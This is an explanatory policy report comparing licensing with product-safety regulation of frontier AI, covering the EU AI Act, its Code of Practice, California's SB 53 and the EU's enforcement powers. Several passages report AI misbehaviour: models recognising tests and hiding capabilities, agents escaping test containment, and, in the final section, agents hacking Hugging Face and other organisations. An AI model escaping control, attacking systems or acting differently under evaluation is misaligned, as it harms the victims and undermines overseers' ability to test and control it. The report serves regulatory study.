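# Licensing Frontier AI or Adapting Product-Safety Law: Two Ways to Regulate the Most Capable Models

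## The two approaches and the four tests

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws and proposals for preventing catastrophes caused by the most capable AI models. Governments can regulate these models specifically, for example by requiring a licence to train or release one, registering the large computing clusters used to train them, or creating a specialised agency. Or they can extend product-safety law, which already determines what requirements a toy, machine or medicine must meet before it can be sold, who checks that it meets them, and when the maker must take it off the market. Statutes often combine elements of both approaches.

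### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means one model can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Developers build such a model through training, in which software adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of internal numbers, while working through very large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Few companies can afford to develop a leading model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

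Capability is hard to measure, so legislators mostly use training compute as a stand-in. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to the category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Commission can also add a model to the category by its own decision, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. California's 2025 statute on frontier models, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability alone. It includes agents built on models, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human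 intervention.

Regulators have three main catastrophes in mind: a model that helps someone build a weapon capable of mass killing, a large cyberattack, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. SB 53 turns these into a legal definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. This wording seems to leave out a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at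 Georgetown University, developers who follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must always assess harmful manipulation as well as weapons threats, cyber offence and loss of control.

Researchers disagree about how much AI adds to these dangers. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compared the alarm over AI and bioweapons with a 2010 panic over synthetic biology, which came to little. They also found that browsing Wikipedia gave pointers much like those students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had got from chatbots in an hour. But that comparison concerns the chatbots of 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those results don't show that the models would give such help, but they differ from what Guha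 and colleagues described.

The subject became urgent in 2026. AI agents undergoing tests attacked real computer systems outside those tests, and the World Internet Conference concluded in a report that the risks of criminal misuse and the risks to critical systems had already turned into tangible harm. The Conference also wrote that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe were still not understood well enough.

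### Licence, registration and product-safety law

A licence is permission from a public authority, without which a developer may not lawfully train, use or release a model. The authority usually reviews the case at length before granting one. In the United States, for example, nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and members of the public can submit comments or take part in hearings before the commission decides.

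In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 summary of a longer white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager suggested that governments might license the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development. As Guha and colleagues describe the idea, a development licence could depend on protection against theft and on a risk assessment before training starts.

Registration is a duty to tell a public authority about a model, developer or computing cluster, with no need to wait for permission. For example, a company that makes or imports a chemical in the EU above a certain quantity must file a dossier on it with the European Chemicals Agency. The agency checks that the dossier is complete, but does not first decide whether the substance is safe enough to sell. Guha and colleagues found that most proposals for registering AI models call for a government database with details of each model's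 design, size, training process and training data, and for a ban on operating unregistered models. A developer who fails to file would therefore break the law, but one who has filed could operate the model unless another rule prevented it.

A manufacturer can sell a toaster in the EU without getting permission or registering it. Before selling it, the manufacturer must check the design against the legal safety requirements, keep the technical documents and put the CE mark on the product. For some riskier products, an outside body has to carry out this check, called a conformity assessment. If the toasters catch fire, the manufacturer must correct or recall them, and the authorities can order it to do so.

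| | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence (nuclear plant) | If the law reaches training: obtain permission, on evidence about security and risk | Obtain permission, on evidence that the model meets safety standards | Keep to the licence's conditions, accept audits, report incidents; risk losing the licence |
| Registration (chemical) | If the law reaches training: file details of the developer, model or cluster | File or update the details, without waiting for a verdict on safety | Keep the entry current; under some regimes, report serious incidents |
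| Product-safety law (toaster) | Usually nothing | Check the product against the legal requirements and document the result | Watch for dangers, correct the product or withdraw it |

Medicines do not fit this table. Drug law is product law. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, its requirements apply to the individual drug and only through it to the company. Yet a company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. For the company, this pre-market approval is much like applying to run a reactor. A vaccine maker in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and clinical studies, draft labelling and information about the manufacturer, then waits for an extensive review and sometimes an inspection. The resulting approval is called a licence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats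 the American regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear power as three models of "approval regulation".

A "registration" can also require official approval. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether to register a pesticide by weighing its costs against its benefits. Guha and colleagues concede that the line between registering and licensing is "often blurry". An AI law's label therefore matters less than whether and when a developer has to wait for an official decision.

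### Several choices in one

Besides choosing which tradition to follow, anyone drafting such a law has several other decisions to make. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, lists the scope of the regime, the requirements and the regulatory institution. Regimes differ just as much in when the duties begin and who carries the burden of proof.

The first test is scope. A law can regulate the model, usually once its training compute passes a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this trigger is becoming less useful. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better the longer it computes on a question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Training compute does not include this later computation. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

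Their alternative is to regulate the company. A developer that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research would be covered whatever its models look like. Banks and insurers are already regulated this way, because their products change quickly and one failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Company-level rules can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen algorithm, a saboteur on the staff, or two models that are dangerous only in combination. But a spending threshold would miss a dangerous model built cheaply by a small firm, and the California legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The act uses both a model trigger and a company trigger. Its basic duties depend on training compute, and its heavier ones apply only to developers with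 annual revenue above $500 million.

Governments could also regulate computing clusters, because large training runs need scarce, advanced chips, which can be physically controlled. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky models, with access to the latest chips as the incentive to take part.

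Finally, a law can regulate uses of AI, such as lending or hiring. The duties then fall largely on the bank or employer that deploys the system. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this suits catastrophic risk, because a flaw such as a tendency to deceive would arise during training, and the user could neither detect nor repair it. They also dispute the common belief that use-based rules are less burdensome. They read a 2025 Texas bill as defining regulated decisions so broadly that a business might have needed an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

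Product-safety law traditionally applies once a product reaches the market, and that starting point carries over to AI. The definition of a general-purpose model on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But a company may run a powerful model on its own computers for months before selling access, or never sell access at all. This internal deployment is one reason some people want to license training, since an unreleased model can still be stolen or do damage. A law can also address internal use without requiring a licence. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

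The choice of regulator is partly a choice about expertise. The candidates include a new agency, an existing ministry, a private body that the government licenses to inspect developers (an independent verification organisation), and the courts, which act only after harm has occurred. California assigned incident reports to an emergency services office. The European Commission supervises the most capable models through its AI Office.

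The last test is who bears the burden of proof. In the strictest version, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* favours, a developer must present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the model will be acceptably safe, before development begins, and the project stops if the argument fails. Under product-safety rules like those for toasters, the maker vouches for its own product and the authorities must find any fault. The EU's Code of Practice lies in between. Developers who sign it must show that every systemic risk is at an acceptable level before release, but, as CSET observes, they decide for themselves what level is acceptable. They must set that level in advance and in measurable terms, so that they cannot quietly relax it just before launch. Whether a regulator or the developer sets the level may matter more than whether the result is called a licence.

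### What would count as evidence

Four tests allow a comparison of regimes that differ on so many points.

A law covers catastrophic risk if it imposes some duty early enough for someone to prevent harm from weapons assistance, cyberattacks and loss of control. Much of the evidence comes from comparing the law's thresholds, definitions and exemptions with existing models and past incidents. The rest concerns whether the required checks work. A duty to test a model is weak evidence of coverage if the tests miss what they are meant to detect. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

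Legal certainty means that a developer can work out beforehand whether a law applies and what compliance involves. SB 53 supplies usable criteria. It tells California's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions, to consider whether a developer can know before training or deployment that the act will apply, how complicated the determination is, and whether anyone outside the company can verify it. Clear official guidance, consistent decisions and court rulings count in a regime's favour. Questions with several defensible answers count against it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list a number of them for training compute alone, such as whether to include the computing that generated artificial training data, or whether to count a failed run twice when the developer restarts it from a saved point. The substance of a duty can be just as unclear as its scope. Guha and colleagues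 note that machine-learning research has no agreed way of quantifying catastrophic risk.

Institutional capacity is the ability of a public body to do what the law assigns to it. Signs of it include technical staff, money, access to models, legal powers and, best of all, a record of sound decisions made on time, which a regime may need years to build. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that the agency, eligibility criteria and pre-market standards for a licensing regime would take "months, if not years" to establish. A World Internet Conference study of 24 countries on 22 indicators found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study used public documents up to August 2026,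 so it is better evidence of what governments have set up than of how well it performs.

Guha and colleagues define political feasibility as the ability of Congress to pass the necessary legislation, or of regulators to navigate political constraints. They set it aside to concentrate on design, but it can decide the choice between two whole approaches. The best evidence of feasibility is a statute in force, followed by a bill that passed but was vetoed, and then by a draft or a speech. Concessions also count, since a bill may become law only after losing the provision that mattered, and so does executive action. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and expressly barred reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The president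 had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

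## The EU's product-safety system and the AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU modelled the core of its AI Act on its laws for toys, lifts and machines. Those laws follow a shared pattern, the New Legislative Framework, which the EU set out in acts of 2008 and 2019. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe the Act as product-safety law to which legislators later added other material, including separate rules for general-purpose models.

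### A table saw, from design to recall

Suppose a company wants to sell a table saw to carpenters' workshops. The saw must meet the essential requirements in EU machinery law, which set the result a maker must achieve but leave the method open. One requires the company to design the saw so that nobody can be hurt by touching its moving parts or, where some risk remains, to fit guards or other protective devices. The law does not specify how thick the guard should be or how fast the blade must stop.

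Those details come from technical standards, which the European Commission requests from one or more of three recognised private organisations: CEN for general matters, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, as it explained in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Authorities must then presume that a saw built to the standard meets the essential requirements that the standard covers. The company may ignore the standard, but then it must prove with its own evidence that the saw is safe enough.

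The next step is the conformity assessment, in which the company works through the saw's hazards, tests the design and compiles a technical file. As with the toaster, the makers of most machines do this alone. Table saws are on a list of more dangerous machines, so their makers may do it alone only if they have followed harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body, an outside organisation (usually private) whose competence a national authority has checked. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the saw.

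Once products are on sale, each country's market surveillance authorities test them and investigate accidents. If the saw's guard cracks after three months, the authority can require the company to correct the design, withdraw the saw (stop sales of units still with dealers) or recall it (take back units from workshops). If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the saw.

The rationale is that the maker knows the design best and should therefore judge it. This saves officials a great deal of time, but it works only if the maker has clear criteria for judging the product.

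### The same steps for AI

The AI Act bans a short list of practices, regulates "high-risk" systems in detail and leaves most other systems to voluntary codes. A system here means a model plus the interface and other parts that make it usable. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Some systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. A camera that stops a saw's blade when it detects a hand is a safety component, and the AI Act treats such components as high-risk if that type of product needs an outside check. An amending law of July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed this group. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone.

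Other systems are high-risk because of their use. An annex to the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The Commission can add uses within these areas by a simplified procedure, but adding a ninth area would need new legislation.

In both groups the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The high-risk rules do not cover a language model sold to summarise meetings, but they do cover the same model sold to rank job applicants. Even then the provider may opt out if the system does only a minor task, such as preparing material for a human decision, and does not profile people. No official reviews that judgement in advance. The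 provider must document it and enter the system in an EU database, a duty that the Digital Omnibus kept but simplified.

The provider of a tool for ranking applicants has to meet essential requirements on data, documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. At the centre is risk management, which the Act sets out as a cycle:

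1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate those risks, also for reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Add any risks that emerge from data collected after sale.
4. Take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose.

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes how established industries estimate risk. Assessors place each hazard on a grid of severity (from temporary discomfort to death) and likelihood, and a written policy sets which squares are tolerable. A saw maker can fill in the grid from accident records, but the provider of the hiring tool must decide how severe a hidden bias against older applicants is, and existing risk-management standards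 give it no real help. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission set the limits of tolerable risk itself, for instance by requiring an investigation whenever a job-evaluation system's scores consistently differ by 20% between protected groups.

Providers mostly assess themselves. In seven of the eight listed areas the Act provides for no outside check at all.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale | Duties apply from |
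|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider, if it follows harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven listed areas | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and similar products | As the product's own law requires; where that law lets makers who follow standards assess themselves, standards must cover the AI requirements too | 2 August 2028 |
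| AI in machinery | As machinery law requires, with AI requirements that the Commission must add to it | By 2 August 2028 |

Before the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act, Kaminski and Selbst read the Act as requiring an outside check for all AI in regulated products. Under the amendment, a maker need not choose an outside check merely because the product contains a high-risk AI system. Kaminski and Selbst were most surprised that providers of AI for critical infrastructure may certify themselves. This is surprising because a failure in critical infrastructure could hurt far more people than a faulty saw could.

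If a provider learns after sale that its system no longer complies, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also tell the authorities. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover.

Frontier developers come under these rules when they sell a high-risk system built on their own model. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office, rather than national authorities, sole supervision of most such systems. Its officials may enter premises in the EU, copy records and order access to the system, and it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. The AI Office is also responsible for any outside check such a system needs before sale, although notified bodies carry it out. This is the nearest the high-risk rules come to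 official pre-market approval of a frontier company's product, but it applies narrowly. AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure generally stays with national authorities, which leaves mainly biometric systems whose providers have not followed standards.

### Where general-purpose models do not fit

Some critics doubt that the product-safety template suits even a hiring tool. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit call the Act a "legal medley" of product safety and fundamental rights, and warn that it may deliver too little of either. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a 2025 study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues think it may be hard to establish compliance with human rights through a conformity assessment. Kaminski and Selbst add that a law that relies on recalls allows some harm before anyone acts, whereas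 EU courts normally consider whether someone has violated a right, not how much damage resulted.

General-purpose models raise more basic difficulties because they have no particular task. The high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose at nearly every step, since a provider cannot say which data are representative, what accuracy is appropriate or which risks are foreseeable until it knows what the system is for. Kaminski and Selbst observe that the Act is based on the assumption that one company develops an AI system and another uses it for a particular task.

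The Act deals with this by moving the duties downstream. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, with everything that entails. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original developer must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. (Companies that supply a model for someone else's high-risk system must still agree in writing on the information and access they will provide.)

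These rules also do not cover the use of a general assistant to get help with a pathogen. No provider gives that as the intended purpose, and none of the eight areas includes it. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse only for systems that are already high-risk.

The hazards are also harder to list. Makers have known for generations that a saw can cut, throw a piece of wood back at the user, or give an electric shock. Engineers can also divide an engine or a conventional program into parts and check each one. Pouget and Zuhdi compare machine-learning systems to the human body, because nobody designed the internal workings by hand and developers have to learn how the system behaves by testing it. Tests reveal little about situations that nobody thought to include. Waymo and Cruise had logged more than a million miles of evaluations with their driverless cars, which perform only one task,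 and unacceptable accidents still occurred.

Unlike a saw, an AI system can change after it is sold. A developer can replace the model behind an online service overnight, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. This seems workable for a hiring tool with a fixed update plan, but it is much less workable for a general-purpose model, because training meant to improve one skill can change how the model behaves on other tasks.

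The transitional rule in the Digital Omnibus has the same weakness. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new duties begin may keep selling that type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The rule is easy to apply to saws, but when a developer revises a service every few weeks, people will argue about which revision was significant.

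Finally, a good standard needs an agreed test. Pouget and Zuhdi point to the Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose HIV or Covid-19. It sets the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople should carry them out, and the scores a test must reach. They found nothing comparable for AI. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had examined eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail. A transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers defined five measurable levels but did not specify which level a given risk requires. The international safety standard for software recommended against any use of AI in safety-critical systems. This evidence dates from early 2024, before most of the EU's own standards had even been drafted.

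### Can the standards catch up?

Supporters of the product-safety approach can reasonably reply that the framework never required legislators to know the tests in advance. The EU wrote open-ended requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, so that standards committees could work out the details and update them as methods improve, without amending the Act. The requirements bind providers even where no standard exists. If the standards organisations fail to produce one, the Commission can write "common specifications" with much the same effect.

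Standards are a good answer to the lack of tests and a partial answer to unknown hazards and changing behaviour. They do not solve the problem of purpose, because they only fill in the duties for systems that the Act already covers. A standards committee cannot bring a general assistant under the eight listed areas. Legislators instead gave general-purpose models their own rules, to which conformity assessment does not apply.

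Private organisations write the standards under the Act, yet Kaminski and Selbst expect these to become the real law for most companies. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft interior. Pouget and Zuhdi report that standards writers at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set limits for acceptable risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. They would probably feel no more confident about setting an acceptable risk of mass death.

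The standards have come slowly. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee. By October 2025 they were so far behind that they changed their procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result at the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the committee will deal with the comments in the next edition. The two organisations called this change "exceptional and temporary".

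The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the reference. EN 18286 covers the quality management system. It sets out how a company should organise and document its work, but not how accurate a hiring tool must be or how to test it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates its effect. Quality management was probably the easiest place to start, since companies in other industries have worked to such standards for decades.

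The more technical standards are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026. The logging standard went out for comment the same month, fifteen months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a catalogue entry, gives its publication date as 30 May 2027. The cybersecurity standard was eight months late at the same stage, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a forecast publication date of January 2027. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the joint committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development.

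The Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems are high-risk, the second deadline it had missed, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. A draft was out by June, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, and heard complaints about vague definitions and institutional delays. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but even the groups that opposed any weakening of the Act wanted guidance and standards sooner.

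The EU responded by postponing the duties. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these dates, and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Its preamble gives two reasons for the delay: the standards on which the law depends were late, and so was the appointment of national authorities.

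On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission over how open the standards organisations are about their work on AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness usually means more consultation, which is hard to fit into the little time left. EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard appears on its forecast date and takes as long to reach the Journal, providers will have roughly three months to adapt before December 2027.

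The new dates are fixed. If the standards are not ready by then and the Commission has written no specifications of its own, the provider of a hiring tool will have to assess its own compliance using only the text of the Act, and the provider of a biometric system will have to find a notified body to assess the system.

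## The EU's added rules for the most capable models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still amending the draft. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", its term for much the same kind of model. France, Germany and Italy opposed this, and that November they proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter that requires documentation for every general-purpose model and adds safety duties for the most capable ones.

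Those safety duties take up less than a page of the Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail, roughly as one would expect from that compromise. The chapter differs greatly from the rules for saws and hiring tools. It has no CE mark, notified body or list of uses. The duties apply to the model however customers use it, and the AI Office supervises developers in place of 27 sets of national authorities. But legislators kept the starting point of product law, that a company takes on duties by placing something on the market.

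### Crossing the threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a guide to which models are general-purpose. The added rules start at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models.

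The provider must then register the model by notifying the Commission. The text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* page sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the condition or after the provider learns that it will. Developers plan the computing for a large training run well in advance, so the Commission should normally hear of a model before its training ends.

A provider can use the notice to argue that its model is an exception. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the argument must rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A provider might therefore succeed by showing that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is mediocre, but probably not by pointing only to good safeguards.

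Designation, by contrast, brings in models that the presumption misses. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that a model below the state of the art may still pose systemic risks, for example through its reach or its scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). An annex, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the data set, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. A scientific panel of independent experts can also vote by simple majority to raise an alert, which can lead to designation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can therefore cover small but very capable models such as o1-mini, provided someone notices them.

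Providers in the upper tier have four more duties under *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

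### The Code of Practice, from framework to incident report

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the upper tier.

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model it expects to be unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, the company must adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will judge and control risks. It then identifies the model's risks. Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the company must also look for others. For each risk, it develops scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model against hospitals.

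The framework must also set the acceptance levels, usually as tiers of capability. For cyber offence, a model in the lowest tier might help an amateur exploit a known flaw, while one in a higher tier might break into a well-defended network by itself. The company has to explain what safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk would be acceptable.

Next, testers must draw out the model's full abilities, using tools and skills comparable to a realistic attacker's, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company then combines the results with other evidence to estimate the risk, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.

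The company then compares the risk estimate with its acceptance levels and decides whether to proceed. If the risk is too high, it must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. This rule covers further development and use as well as release. The company makes the decision itself and explains its reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so officials may not receive it until launch day.

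After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. Once it learns of an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm. The first report can be brief, and fuller ones follow.

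### Signing and refusing

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but *Article 55* reserves the stronger legal presumption of compliance for providers that follow a harmonised standard. The article requires a provider that follows neither to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta therefore has the same statutory duties as Google but has to devise its own proof. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets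 a fine.

A company may not gain much by refusing to sign the voluntary Code. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from the AI Office's questions that it expects each provider either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, and so has an interest in how seriously they take these requests. But if this reading is right, the AI Office is already judging companies that rejected the Code against it.

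### The Commission's powers

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It now has the following powers, which it exercises through the AI Office.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | It needs the material to assess compliance | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so |
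| Request for measures | The measures are necessary and appropriate | Tell the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Interim measures | The case is urgent because of a risk of serious harm, and it has made a preliminary finding of a breach | Order a temporary remedy, such as keeping the model off the market |
| Fine | The provider breached its duties intentionally or negligently | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

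The fine ceiling comes from WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A provider can also be fined for obstruction alone. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, gave three examples: refusing an information request, giving misleading answers and blocking an evaluation.

The Act allows the Commission to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores the request faces a fine. A national authority, by contrast, can ban a dangerous saw outright. Interim measures are closer to a ban, and the Commission can order them even before it opens formal proceedings. They are in an implementing regulation that the Commission adopted in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

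The same regulation lets the Commission demand that evaluators get access to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and that they be able to inspect and change its internal state while using it. This access can go beyond what the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would trace the evaluators' work, so that the company cannot learn the test questions and prepare the model for them. When choosing outside experts, the Commission has to consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months.

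The company also has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the Commission's file. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's powers as among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

### Four months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the Commission could only request access to models it wanted to examine. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack capabilities, for months before Anthropic agreed in June to provide it. Anthropic also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The delay is evidence of how little the EU could insist on at that point, but it doesn't reliably indicate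 how Anthropic would respond to a binding demand.

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the main questions were how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, what access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if it ignores that too.

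In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

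The scientific panel helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the two companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. In November the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

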